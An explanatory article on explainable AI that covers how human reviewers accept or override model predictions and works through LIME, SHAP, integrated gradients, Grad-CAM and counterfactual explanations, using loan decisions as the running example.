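# Explaining a trained model's predictions so that a person can accept or reject them

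## What does it mean to explain a trained model and let a person accept or reject its prediction?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers for the past cases. Many accurate models contain so many of these numbers that even their designers cannot say why a given input led to a given output. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such models understandable to the people who build, use or check them.

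Much of the field produces post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a prediction that a separate method generates after training, without changing the model. An explanation may be a list of weighted features, a heat map over an image, a similar past case or a sentence. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes these methods as approximations that reconstruct a model's reasoning from its inputs and outputs.

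An explanation can help a person decide whether to act on a model's prediction. That person, the reviewer, either accepts the prediction or overrides it with another answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a doctor who sees a forecast that a patient will return to hospital, and a judge who sees an estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending before deciding on bail. Both the doctor and the judge remain accountable for their decisions.

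### A loan application

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built a small version of this arrangement for an experiment with 288 participants. They used a public dataset of 614 loan requests, with eleven facts about each, such as the applicant's income and credit history. They trained a random forest of a hundred decision trees on four fifths of the requests. Each tree puts an application through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the trees then vote. The forest was right on about 83% of the remaining requests.

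From that point the forest stayed fixed, and participants could only agree or disagree with it. One group decided on loan requests without any help. The others also saw the forest's prediction, a confidence score and its overall accuracy, and most of them saw an explanation as well. Depending on the group, this was:

- a bar chart with a score for each fact's contribution to the prediction
- the three most similar past applicants, with the forest's prediction for each
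- an if-then rule that almost always leads to the same prediction
- three altered versions of the application that would have changed the prediction.

The participant then made the final decision. Accepting a prediction is different from granting a loan, because a reviewer can accept the forest's prediction that the bank should refuse an applicant.

Real banks differ from the experiment in two ways. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) summarises a project in which the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a German research institute, interviewed bank staff. It describes a traffic-light system that approves green applications and rejects red ones, so risk analysts decide only the yellow ones. Most such systems also still use if-then rules written by people instead of a trained model.

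### Which explanation, of what

If the bank used one short decision tree instead of a hundred, the loan officer could trace an application from the first test to the answer without a separate explanation. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes them from "ante-hoc" methods, in which designers build explainability into a model that would otherwise lack it. Post-hoc methods suit a bank that already has a model and wants to keep it, but the explanations they produce are separate from the model and may not match it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed.

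Explanations also differ in scope: a local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Hatherley and colleagues give the partial dependence plot as an example of a global explanation. For the loan forest, such a plot could show how the predicted chance of approval changes with income across all applicants. A loan officer reviewing one application mostly needs a local explanation, because the plot may show that income matters a great deal in general without showing whether it mattered for that applicant.

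Finally, methods differ in the access they require. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, it can raise the income on a copy of the application, run the forest again and record what changes. The same method would work on a neural network. A model-specific method uses the model's internal structure, for example by following the application through each of the hundred trees. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), model-specific methods are generally more precise, while model-agnostic ones apply to more kinds of model. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may be limited to model-agnostic methods because it can query the model but not inspect its internal structure.

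### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Random forests and neural networks have no such rules to list. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining the predictions of any model that sorts inputs into classes. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single input.

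The paper also introduced a distinction that much later work relies on, between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. The loan officer has to decide whether to trust a prediction many times a day, while the manager who decides whether to install the forest has to judge the model as a whole. The two judgments can differ, because a good model will still get some applicants wrong and a bad one will get some right by luck.

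Ribeiro and colleagues argued that people usually know something about the subject already, and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a single prediction once they see the reasons for it. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor knows how much each of these should count and can judge the prediction accordingly.

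They argued that a good test score can mislead people about a model as a whole. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis, in both the training and test data. A model that used the number would score well and then fail on new patients. The fault would be hard to detect from the predictions alone, but an explanation that listed the patient number as a reason would reveal it. The loan data contained a similar column, an application number, which Cau and Spano removed before training. If they had kept it and the forest had come to depend on it, an officer who saw it among the reasons for one refusal would have had grounds to doubt every other prediction too.

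The claim about single predictions is the more demanding of the two. It requires that the explanation be faithful, that the reviewer know enough to recognise a poor reason, and that a poor reason be a sign of a wrong answer, though a model can reach a right answer for a poor reason. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, report the critics' point that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that anyone ought to believe the output. Learning how the forest arrived at "refuse" is different from checking whether "refuse" is right, which researchers call verification. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help with verification.

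### The four results of a review

A prediction can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or reject it, so a review has four possible outcomes. The two good ones are accepting a right prediction and rejecting a wrong one. The standard terms for the other two are overreliance, which is accepting a wrong prediction, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that covers both good outcomes, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

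Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four results in an experiment on used cars. Each of the 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. The table gives each result as a share of all decisions, for a group that saw only the advice and a group that also saw a written explanation.

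| Advice | Participant | Final decision | Advice only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right | 50.8% | 53.9% |
| Right | Overrides (underreliance) | Wrong | 24.2% | 21.1% |
| Wrong | Accepts (overreliance) | Wrong | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| Wrong | Overrides | Right | 10.9% | 10.0% |

Participants made the right decision 61.8% of the time with the advice alone and 63.9% of the time with an explanation as well. Both groups would have done better by accepting all the advice. Across all versions of the experiment, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants could still tell good advice from bad to some degree. The advice contained three right answers for every wrong one, so overriding at random would have replaced three right answers for each wrong one it corrected,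 whereas participants replaced about two.

The number of overrides therefore says little without knowing where they fell. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through the case of a model that is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer who follows it two thirds of the time. If every override falls on a wrong prediction, all the final decisions are right. If every override falls on a right one, only a third are. A bank that monitors its loan officers by their override rate could not distinguish these two officers. (The calculation assumes only two possible answers. With more than two, a reviewer can override a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.)

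Lending raises a further difficulty because the right answer depends on events that have not happened yet. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which the model makes the same favourable prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, an officer who accepted both predictions relied on the model properly in the first case and overrelied on it in the second, even though the officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld propose judging the reviewer's strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the reviewer follows the model in cases where it can be expected to do better than the reviewer. This seems a fairer way to assess an individual officer than counting outcomes, as most experiments do, but it is harder to measure. It requires an estimate of how well the officer and the model would each do on cases of that type, and a bank does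 not normally find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Why the model alone is part of the comparison

Researchers who study these arrangements usually hope for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal condition. If E stands for the error of each party on the same set of cases, then

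E(person with model) < min( E(person), E(model) ).

The condition has two comparisons, one with the person alone and one with the model alone, and it is easy to report only the first. Suppose a loan officer working alone decides 70 applications in 100 correctly, and the forest decides 83 correctly. An officer who accepts every prediction gets 83 right, a large improvement on 70, without checking anything. To reach 84, the officer has to overturn one more wrong prediction than right ones. Only the comparison with the forest alone can show whether the officer's review improved the decisions.

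Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that had reported that explanations helped people. People did do better with help than alone, but none of the studies compared showed complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone. In one study, people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% of the time with a model and its explanations, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 without help and $232,000 with it, while the model alone was off by $200,000. In a study of loan defaults, the model's help closed about two thirds of the gap between people's own score and the model's.

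Bansal and colleagues suggested that the choice of tasks might be a cause. When a model is much more accurate than the people reviewing it, they may make mistakes on all the cases the model gets wrong and on many others, so they can correct little. A less accurate reviewer can still help if they make mistakes on different cases from the model.

### Why institutions want a person there

Accuracy is only one reason to have a reviewer. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles for a person in an automated process. In some, the person corrects for errors, bias or situations that the system does not fit. In others, the person provides resilience when the system fails, justifies decisions, protects the dignity of the people affected or provides accountability.

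For a bank, accountability means that someone answers for a loan refusal. Contestability, which is closely related, requires someone with the power to change the result when an applicant objects. European law gives people a right "to obtain human intervention" in certain automated decisions, as Tech Policy Press noted in *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*.

Unusual cases are also where a reviewer can most clearly improve decisions, because the reviewer may know something that the model's inputs leave out. One bank adviser told the HIIG researchers about a couple on parental leave. He would never have expected the bank to offer them a mortgage, but a caseworker understood their situation and told him to process the application manually. In the running example, an explanation would help with such a case if it showed low income as the main reason for the predicted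 refusal. The officer, who knows that the parents will soon return to work, could then see which fact to discount.

Assigning a person to review a model's predictions does not guarantee that they can meaningfully accept or reject them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, explains why in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Reviewers may lack the time, expertise or authority to disagree, and some fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. They are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough checking. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as equivalent to an automated one. It also warns institutions against using the reviewer's presence to deflect responsibility for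 the system's decisions.

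## How do methods that score the parts of an input work?

One group in the loan experiment saw a bar chart with a score for each fact about the applicant. Researchers call this kind of explanation a feature attribution, because it gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the prediction. The parts can be facts on a form, words in a message or areas of an image.

Four of the best-known methods are LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. LIME and the general version of SHAP are model-agnostic, while integrated gradients and Grad-CAM are model-specific methods for neural networks.

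### LIME

LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near one input, much as a curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. For a loan application, the steps could be as follows.

1. LIME describes the application in a simplified form, as a list of features that are each on or off. "On" means that a fact keeps the applicant's value. "Off" means that a background value, such as the average among past applicants, takes its place.
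2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the application, each with a random set of features turned off.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original application.
5. It fits a short linear model to the weighted results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores that the reviewer sees.

The simplified form can be quite different from the model's actual input. Ribeiro and colleagues represented text by which words were present or absent, even where the model turned the words into long lists of numbers. They divided photographs into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and turned a patch off by making it grey.

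They define the explanation of an input x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The formula therefore balances faithfulness near the input against simplicity. For linear explanations, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

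L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

π_x(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Each copy has two forms, the full input z that goes into the model and the on/off list z′ used for the explanation. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy at a distance of σ gets a weight of about 0.37, and one twice as far away gets about 0.02.

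Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by setting the complexity penalty Ω to infinity for any linear model with more than K features. Searching every possible set of K features would take too long, so LIME chooses them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the final coefficients by ordinary least squares.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. When the method is applied to a model, the participants are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for a background case.

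Suppose an analyst turns the background case into the real applicant one feature at a time and notes how much the output changes at each step. The change that comes with income may depend on whether debt has already changed. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. For M features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

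where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have background values, so the second bracket is the change that feature i brings when it joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With income, debt and age there are six orders. Income comes first in two of them, last in two, second after debt in one and second after age in one, so the four possible changes get weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

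Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) on this formula. They showed that LIME and several other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one score for each feature that is present. They then listed three properties that such an explanation should have:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output.
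- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this form with all three properties. LIME uses rules of thumb to set its weights and limit the length of its explanations, so its scores generally lack local accuracy, consistency or both.

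### One prediction scored by both methods

An invented model shows how the methods differ. It uses only two features, income and debt, to predict the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. The table lists the model's output for each combination of the applicant's own values and background values, along with the weights that LIME uses in this example and the output of the linear model that LIME fits.

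| Income | Debt | Model's output | LIME weight | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 0.60 | 1 | 0.578 |
| Applicant's | Background | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.244 |
| Background | Applicant's | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.544 |
| Background | Background | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.211 |

The Shapley values involve only two orders in which the inputs can change. If income changes first, the output goes from 0.30 to 0.20, then to 0.60 when debt changes. If debt changes first, the output goes from 0.30 to 0.50, then to 0.60 when income changes.

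Income: ½ × (0.20 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.50) = ½ × (−0.10) + ½ × (+0.10) = 0

Debt: ½ × (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.20) = ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.40 = +0.30

The scores add up to 0.30, which is the difference between the applicant's 0.60 and the background case's 0.30.

LIME fits a linear model with a starting value a, a score b for income and a score c for debt. It chooses them to minimise the weighted squared errors:

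1 × (0.60 − a − b − c)² + 0.5 × (0.20 − a − b)² + 0.5 × (0.50 − a − c)² + 0.25 × (0.30 − a)²

The minimum lies where the derivatives with respect to a, b and c are all zero, which gives three equations:

2.25a + 1.5b + 1.5c = 1.025

1.5a + 1.5b + c = 0.70

1.5a + b + 1.5c = 0.85

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives c = b + 0.30. Substituting this into the other equations gives a ≈ 0.211, b ≈ +0.033 and c ≈ +0.333, so LIME scores income at about +0.03 and debt at about +0.33. The linear model outputs 0.578 for the real applicant instead of 0.60, so these scores lack local accuracy.

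Both calculations are correct. Each averages the same two changes for income, −0.10 when debt has its background value and +0.10 when debt has the applicant's value. Shapley values weight the two changes equally. LIME gives two thirds of the weight to the change measured with the applicant's debt, because those copies are closer to the real application: ⅔ × 0.10 − ⅓ × 0.10 ≈ 0.033. The Shapley value is income's average share of the difference between this applicant and the background case, while the LIME score is the slope of the best simple approximation near this applicant.

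Income's Shapley value is zero because its two effects cancel, even though the model uses income in every combination. A loan officer who read the zero as "income made no difference" would be wrong about this applicant, since replacing the applicant's income with the background value lowers the predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.50. If the bank refuses everyone above 0.55, that change alone would reverse the refusal. Reading the LIME score as a forecast would also mislead the officer, because it suggests a fall of 0.03 when the real fall is 0.10. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists treating a score as the effect of changing the feature among the common mistakes in published applications.

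### What stands in for a missing feature

Someone has to choose the background values that the example took as given, and the choice can reverse the sign of a score. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose each extra €1,000 of monthly income lowers the predicted risk by 0.05, and an applicant earns €3,000. Income scores −0.05 if the background is all past applicants, who earned €2,000 on average, so it appears to count in the applicant's favour. It scores +0.10 if the background is approved applicants, who earned €5,000 on average, so it appears to count against the applicant.

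*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) makes the same point with the example of a rejected applicant. When the background was the whole training set, one of the applicant's features seemed to protect against rejection. The paper concludes that people need access to the background data to interpret the scores. An officer who wants to know why this applicant was rejected when others were accepted needs a comparison with accepted applicants, but a chart of scores does not normally show which comparison was used.

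The background is usually a set of past cases. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that each feature's score is then the average of the scores it would get using each background case separately, provided the method fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Software often uses a random sample of cases to save time, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that drawing a new sample can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

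A second choice is whether the replacement values should fit the values that remain. If the method fills in each missing feature independently, it can create an applicant aged 20 with 30 years of employment. The training data contained no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. The alternative is to average only over cases that resemble the applicant in the known features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, but then assume that features are independent to simplify the calculation.

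Filling in missing features with values that fit the known ones can give credit to features the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show this with a model that has two inputs, x and y, and outputs the square of y. In their data, x equals 5 only in the rare cases where y also equals 5. Knowing that x is 5 therefore reveals y, and the method gives both inputs a score of 11.25, even though the output doesn't depend on x. They found the same problem in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. Seven of its ten features had no effect on the output but received nonzero scores. All seven scored zero when the researchers replaced missing features with fixed baseline values instead.

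The difference matters to a reviewer who wants to know whether a model relies on something it should not, such as an applicant's sex. If replacements are fitted to the known values, a score for sex might only mean that sex is correlated with a feature the model does use. The uniqueness proof still holds once someone has fixed how to treat missing features, so Sundararajan and Najmi seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that the existence of several "Shapley values" deprives the proof of its meaning. But the proof doesn't determine which treatment to choose, and Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about this for correlated features. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that the choice greatly affects the scores when the correlation is strong.

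### Why SHAP has to approximate

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features. The loan data has eleven features, which make 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations. With a background of 100 past cases, explaining one prediction takes about 200,000 model runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features, which make more than a million combinations.

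The simplest way round the problem is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer runs for the same accuracy. It follows LIME's procedure but replaces LIME's weights with

weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features that are on and C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. LIME gives its largest weights to copies with nearly everything on, because they are closest to the original. Kernel SHAP gives equally large weights to copies with nearly everything off. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, which forces the linear model to match the real output exactly in those two cases.

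In the two-feature example, this fixes the starting value at 0.30 and the total at 0.60. If income scores b, debt must score 0.30 − b. The errors on the other two combinations are then −0.10 − b and −0.10 + b, and the sum of their squares is smallest when b is 0. Income therefore scores 0 and debt scores 0.30. These are the Shapley values, and LIME's method produces them when only its weights are changed.

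For forests such as the one in the loan experiment, a later method called TreeSHAP computes exact values by following all the combinations through each tree together instead of trying each one separately. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each extra feature. The values are exact only for the chosen treatment of missing features, and TreeSHAP's two standard settings give different scores when features are correlated.

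### Integrated gradients

An image may contain tens of thousands of pixels, far too many to test every combination. For neural networks, computing the gradient takes less computation. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes slightly, and software for training networks already computes it for every input at once.

The gradient at the input can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input appears not to matter, although it produced the entire output.

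Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F( b + α(x − b) ) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the flat function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

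With the exact integral, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(b). Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of F(x) − F(b). A developer can check the total and add more points if it is too far off.

Integrated gradients changes all the features together, whereas the Shapley calculation changes them one at a time, so their scores can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller number at every point between the baseline and the inputs. The Shapley calculation gives each input half, because the output rises only once both have changed. The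 researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

They also claimed that their method is the only one with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims. It offers four new sets of properties, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

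For an image, the result is a heat map with a score for each pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They colored pixels green if they raised the predicted grade and red if they lowered it. The scores clustered on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. The spots were green at the edges and red inside, which the researchers took as a sign that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

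The choice of baseline affects such a map. Because the formula multiplies by x_i − b_i, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, even if darkness raises the network's prediction of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for images as a natural sign of absence, while Sarpong and Commey consider it almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image. A black baseline seems hard to defend for medical scans in which dark areas are informative.

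### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, that produces a coarser heat map with much less computation. The method was designed for convolutional neural networks, which process an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where the filter's pattern appears in the image. Filters in the last of these layers tend to respond to whole parts of objects, and their feature maps still show where those parts are.

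Grad-CAM first measures how much each feature map matters to the class in question. If y is the network's score for the class, A_k is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of positions in the grid, the importance of that map is the average gradient over the grid:

w_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

It then adds the feature maps together, each multiplied by its importance, and sets negative totals to zero:

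heat(i, j) = max( 0, Σ w_k × A_k(i, j) ), summed over all maps k

If two feature maps have importances of 0.5 and −0.2, the heat at a position where their values are 2 and 3 is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Where the values are 0 and 4, the total is −0.8, so the map shows no heat there. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those areas probably belong to other classes. In their photograph of a cat and a dog, the heat map for each animal covers only that animal.

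The heat map therefore shows where the network found evidence for a class. It omits evidence against the class, which a doctor deciding whether to override a diagnosis might want to see. The map is also coarse, because Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with final grids of 14 by 14, which software stretches to fit the image. The smooth edges of the coloured area do not reflect fine detail in the calculation. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a map can locate the cat without making clear why the network predicted "tiger cat" over another kind. Similarly, a bright area on a chest X-ray would not show a radiologist whether the network responded to the shape of a shadow, its density or a mark on the film.

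### Costs and limits

The table compares what the methods need. The figures are typical ones and depend on the settings.

| Method | Models | Work for one prediction | Do the scores add up to the change in output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Any | Thousands of model runs | Not in general |
| Kernel SHAP | Any | A sample of combinations, each run on every background case | Yes |
| TreeSHAP | Trees and forests | One calculation through each tree | Yes |
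| Integrated gradients | Networks with gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Yes, closely |
| Grad-CAM | Mainly image networks | One run forward and part of one backward | No |

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. A loan officer could wait that long. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes, which is too long for a radiologist with many scans to read.

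An explanation's form limits what it can express, and more computing power does not remove that limit. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its brownish sepia tint. LIME can only turn patches of the image on or off. The tint covers the whole image, so no patch accounts for the label, and LIME cannot express the real reason however many copies it makes. A reviewer would still see some patches highlighted and might look for a meaning in them.

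If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no short list of linear weights can describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies and show this figure to the user. Methods that give each feature one score also hide interactions between features, as the zero for income did. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions either.

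LIME's random copies make its explanations somewhat less stable. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, created data with eight features and six regions, where only three features determined the answer within each region. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region, and recorded the top three features each time. The top three varied between runs. In several regions, LIME mostly selected features that separate the regions from one another and missed those that mattered within the region. When the researchers drew the copies ten times closer to one of the cases, LIME found the right three features for that case.

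The instability depends on the model and the data. In the same study, 50 runs on cases from a model of criminal reoffending kept choosing the same features, including age and race. Repeating the explanation is therefore an easy way to check for instability, although a stable explanation can still be based on copies that differ too much from the case.

These scores describe the model's behavior, not causes in the world. A high score for debt means that debt moved this model's output relative to some background, but it doesn't show whether debt makes people default. Scores can add up to the right total without being faithful, so researchers test faithfulness separately. Testing whether scores help people decide requires experiments with reviewers.

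### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

All four methods are still common, and researchers tend to choose among them by type of data. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) describes SHAP as the most widely used method in Alzheimer's research. Researchers in that field apply SHAP and LIME mainly to tables of patient data and Grad-CAM to brain scans. Two 2026 studies of malaria diagnosis from images combined several methods. *Beyond Accuracy* used Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that needs no gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP. *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

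Default settings have changed little. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared methods using 100 background cases for Kernel SHAP, 5,000 altered copies for LIME and 50 points for integrated gradients. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same number of copies for their LIME timings a decade earlier.

Sources differ on which models Grad-CAM can be used with. *On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability* (2026) describes it as typically restricted to convolutional networks and uses SHAP for finer detail. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) notes that researchers have extended this family of methods to transformers, the design behind most language models and many newer image models.

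*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for Britain's National Health Service in which SHAP results would inform the hazard log and safety case for a clinical system. The results would help assess the model as a whole, before or between decisions. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* likewise observes that people mostly use post-hoc methods in offline analysis, where a developer has time to vary the background, repeat the run and compare methods. A loan officer or doctor deciding a case usually sees one chart, made with settings that someone else chose.

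## What other kinds of explanation can a reviewer be shown?

A chart of feature scores does not show what would have changed the prediction, as the example of income's Shapley value of zero illustrated. Instead of scores, other kinds of explanation show the reviewer an altered application, a rule, a set of past cases or a written argument.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000.

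The search for a counterfactual resembles training, with the roles of model and data exchanged: the model's internal numbers stay fixed, and the software adjusts the input until the output reaches a chosen target. Wachter and colleagues write the problem as

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the target output. The squared term grows as the altered application's output moves away from the target, and d measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The software solves for x′, then repeatedly raises λ to give the target more weight and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

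For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k, summed over all features k

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a past applicant's value and the median. Dividing by it puts income and years of employment on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

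In the invented loan model, the applicant's predicted risk is 0.60 and the bank refuses everyone above 0.55. Suppose the applicant earns €2,000 a month and owes €12,000. The background values are €2,600 for income and €6,000 for debt, and the median absolute deviations are €400 and €3,000 respectively.

| Change | Predicted risk | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to €2,600 | 0.50 | 600 / 400 = 1.5 |
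| Debt falls to €6,000 | 0.20 | 6,000 / 3,000 = 2 |
| Both | 0.30 | 3.5 |

All three changes reverse the refusal, and the change in income is the smallest. If incomes at this bank varied less, with a deviation of €200, the same change in income would have a distance of 3, and the change in debt would be the smallest. The explanation would then mention debt instead of income, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed.

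One prediction has many true counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues search for them from several random starting points, which can give the reader a varied set.

The choice of distance can also produce impossible counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a plain squared distance, the search gave one student a grade average of −1.6. It also gave race, coded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3. After they fixed both problems, the explanation for one Black student was that the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. This showed that the network's prediction depended on race. The explanations for white students never changed race, so a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is not evidence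 that the feature was irrelevant.

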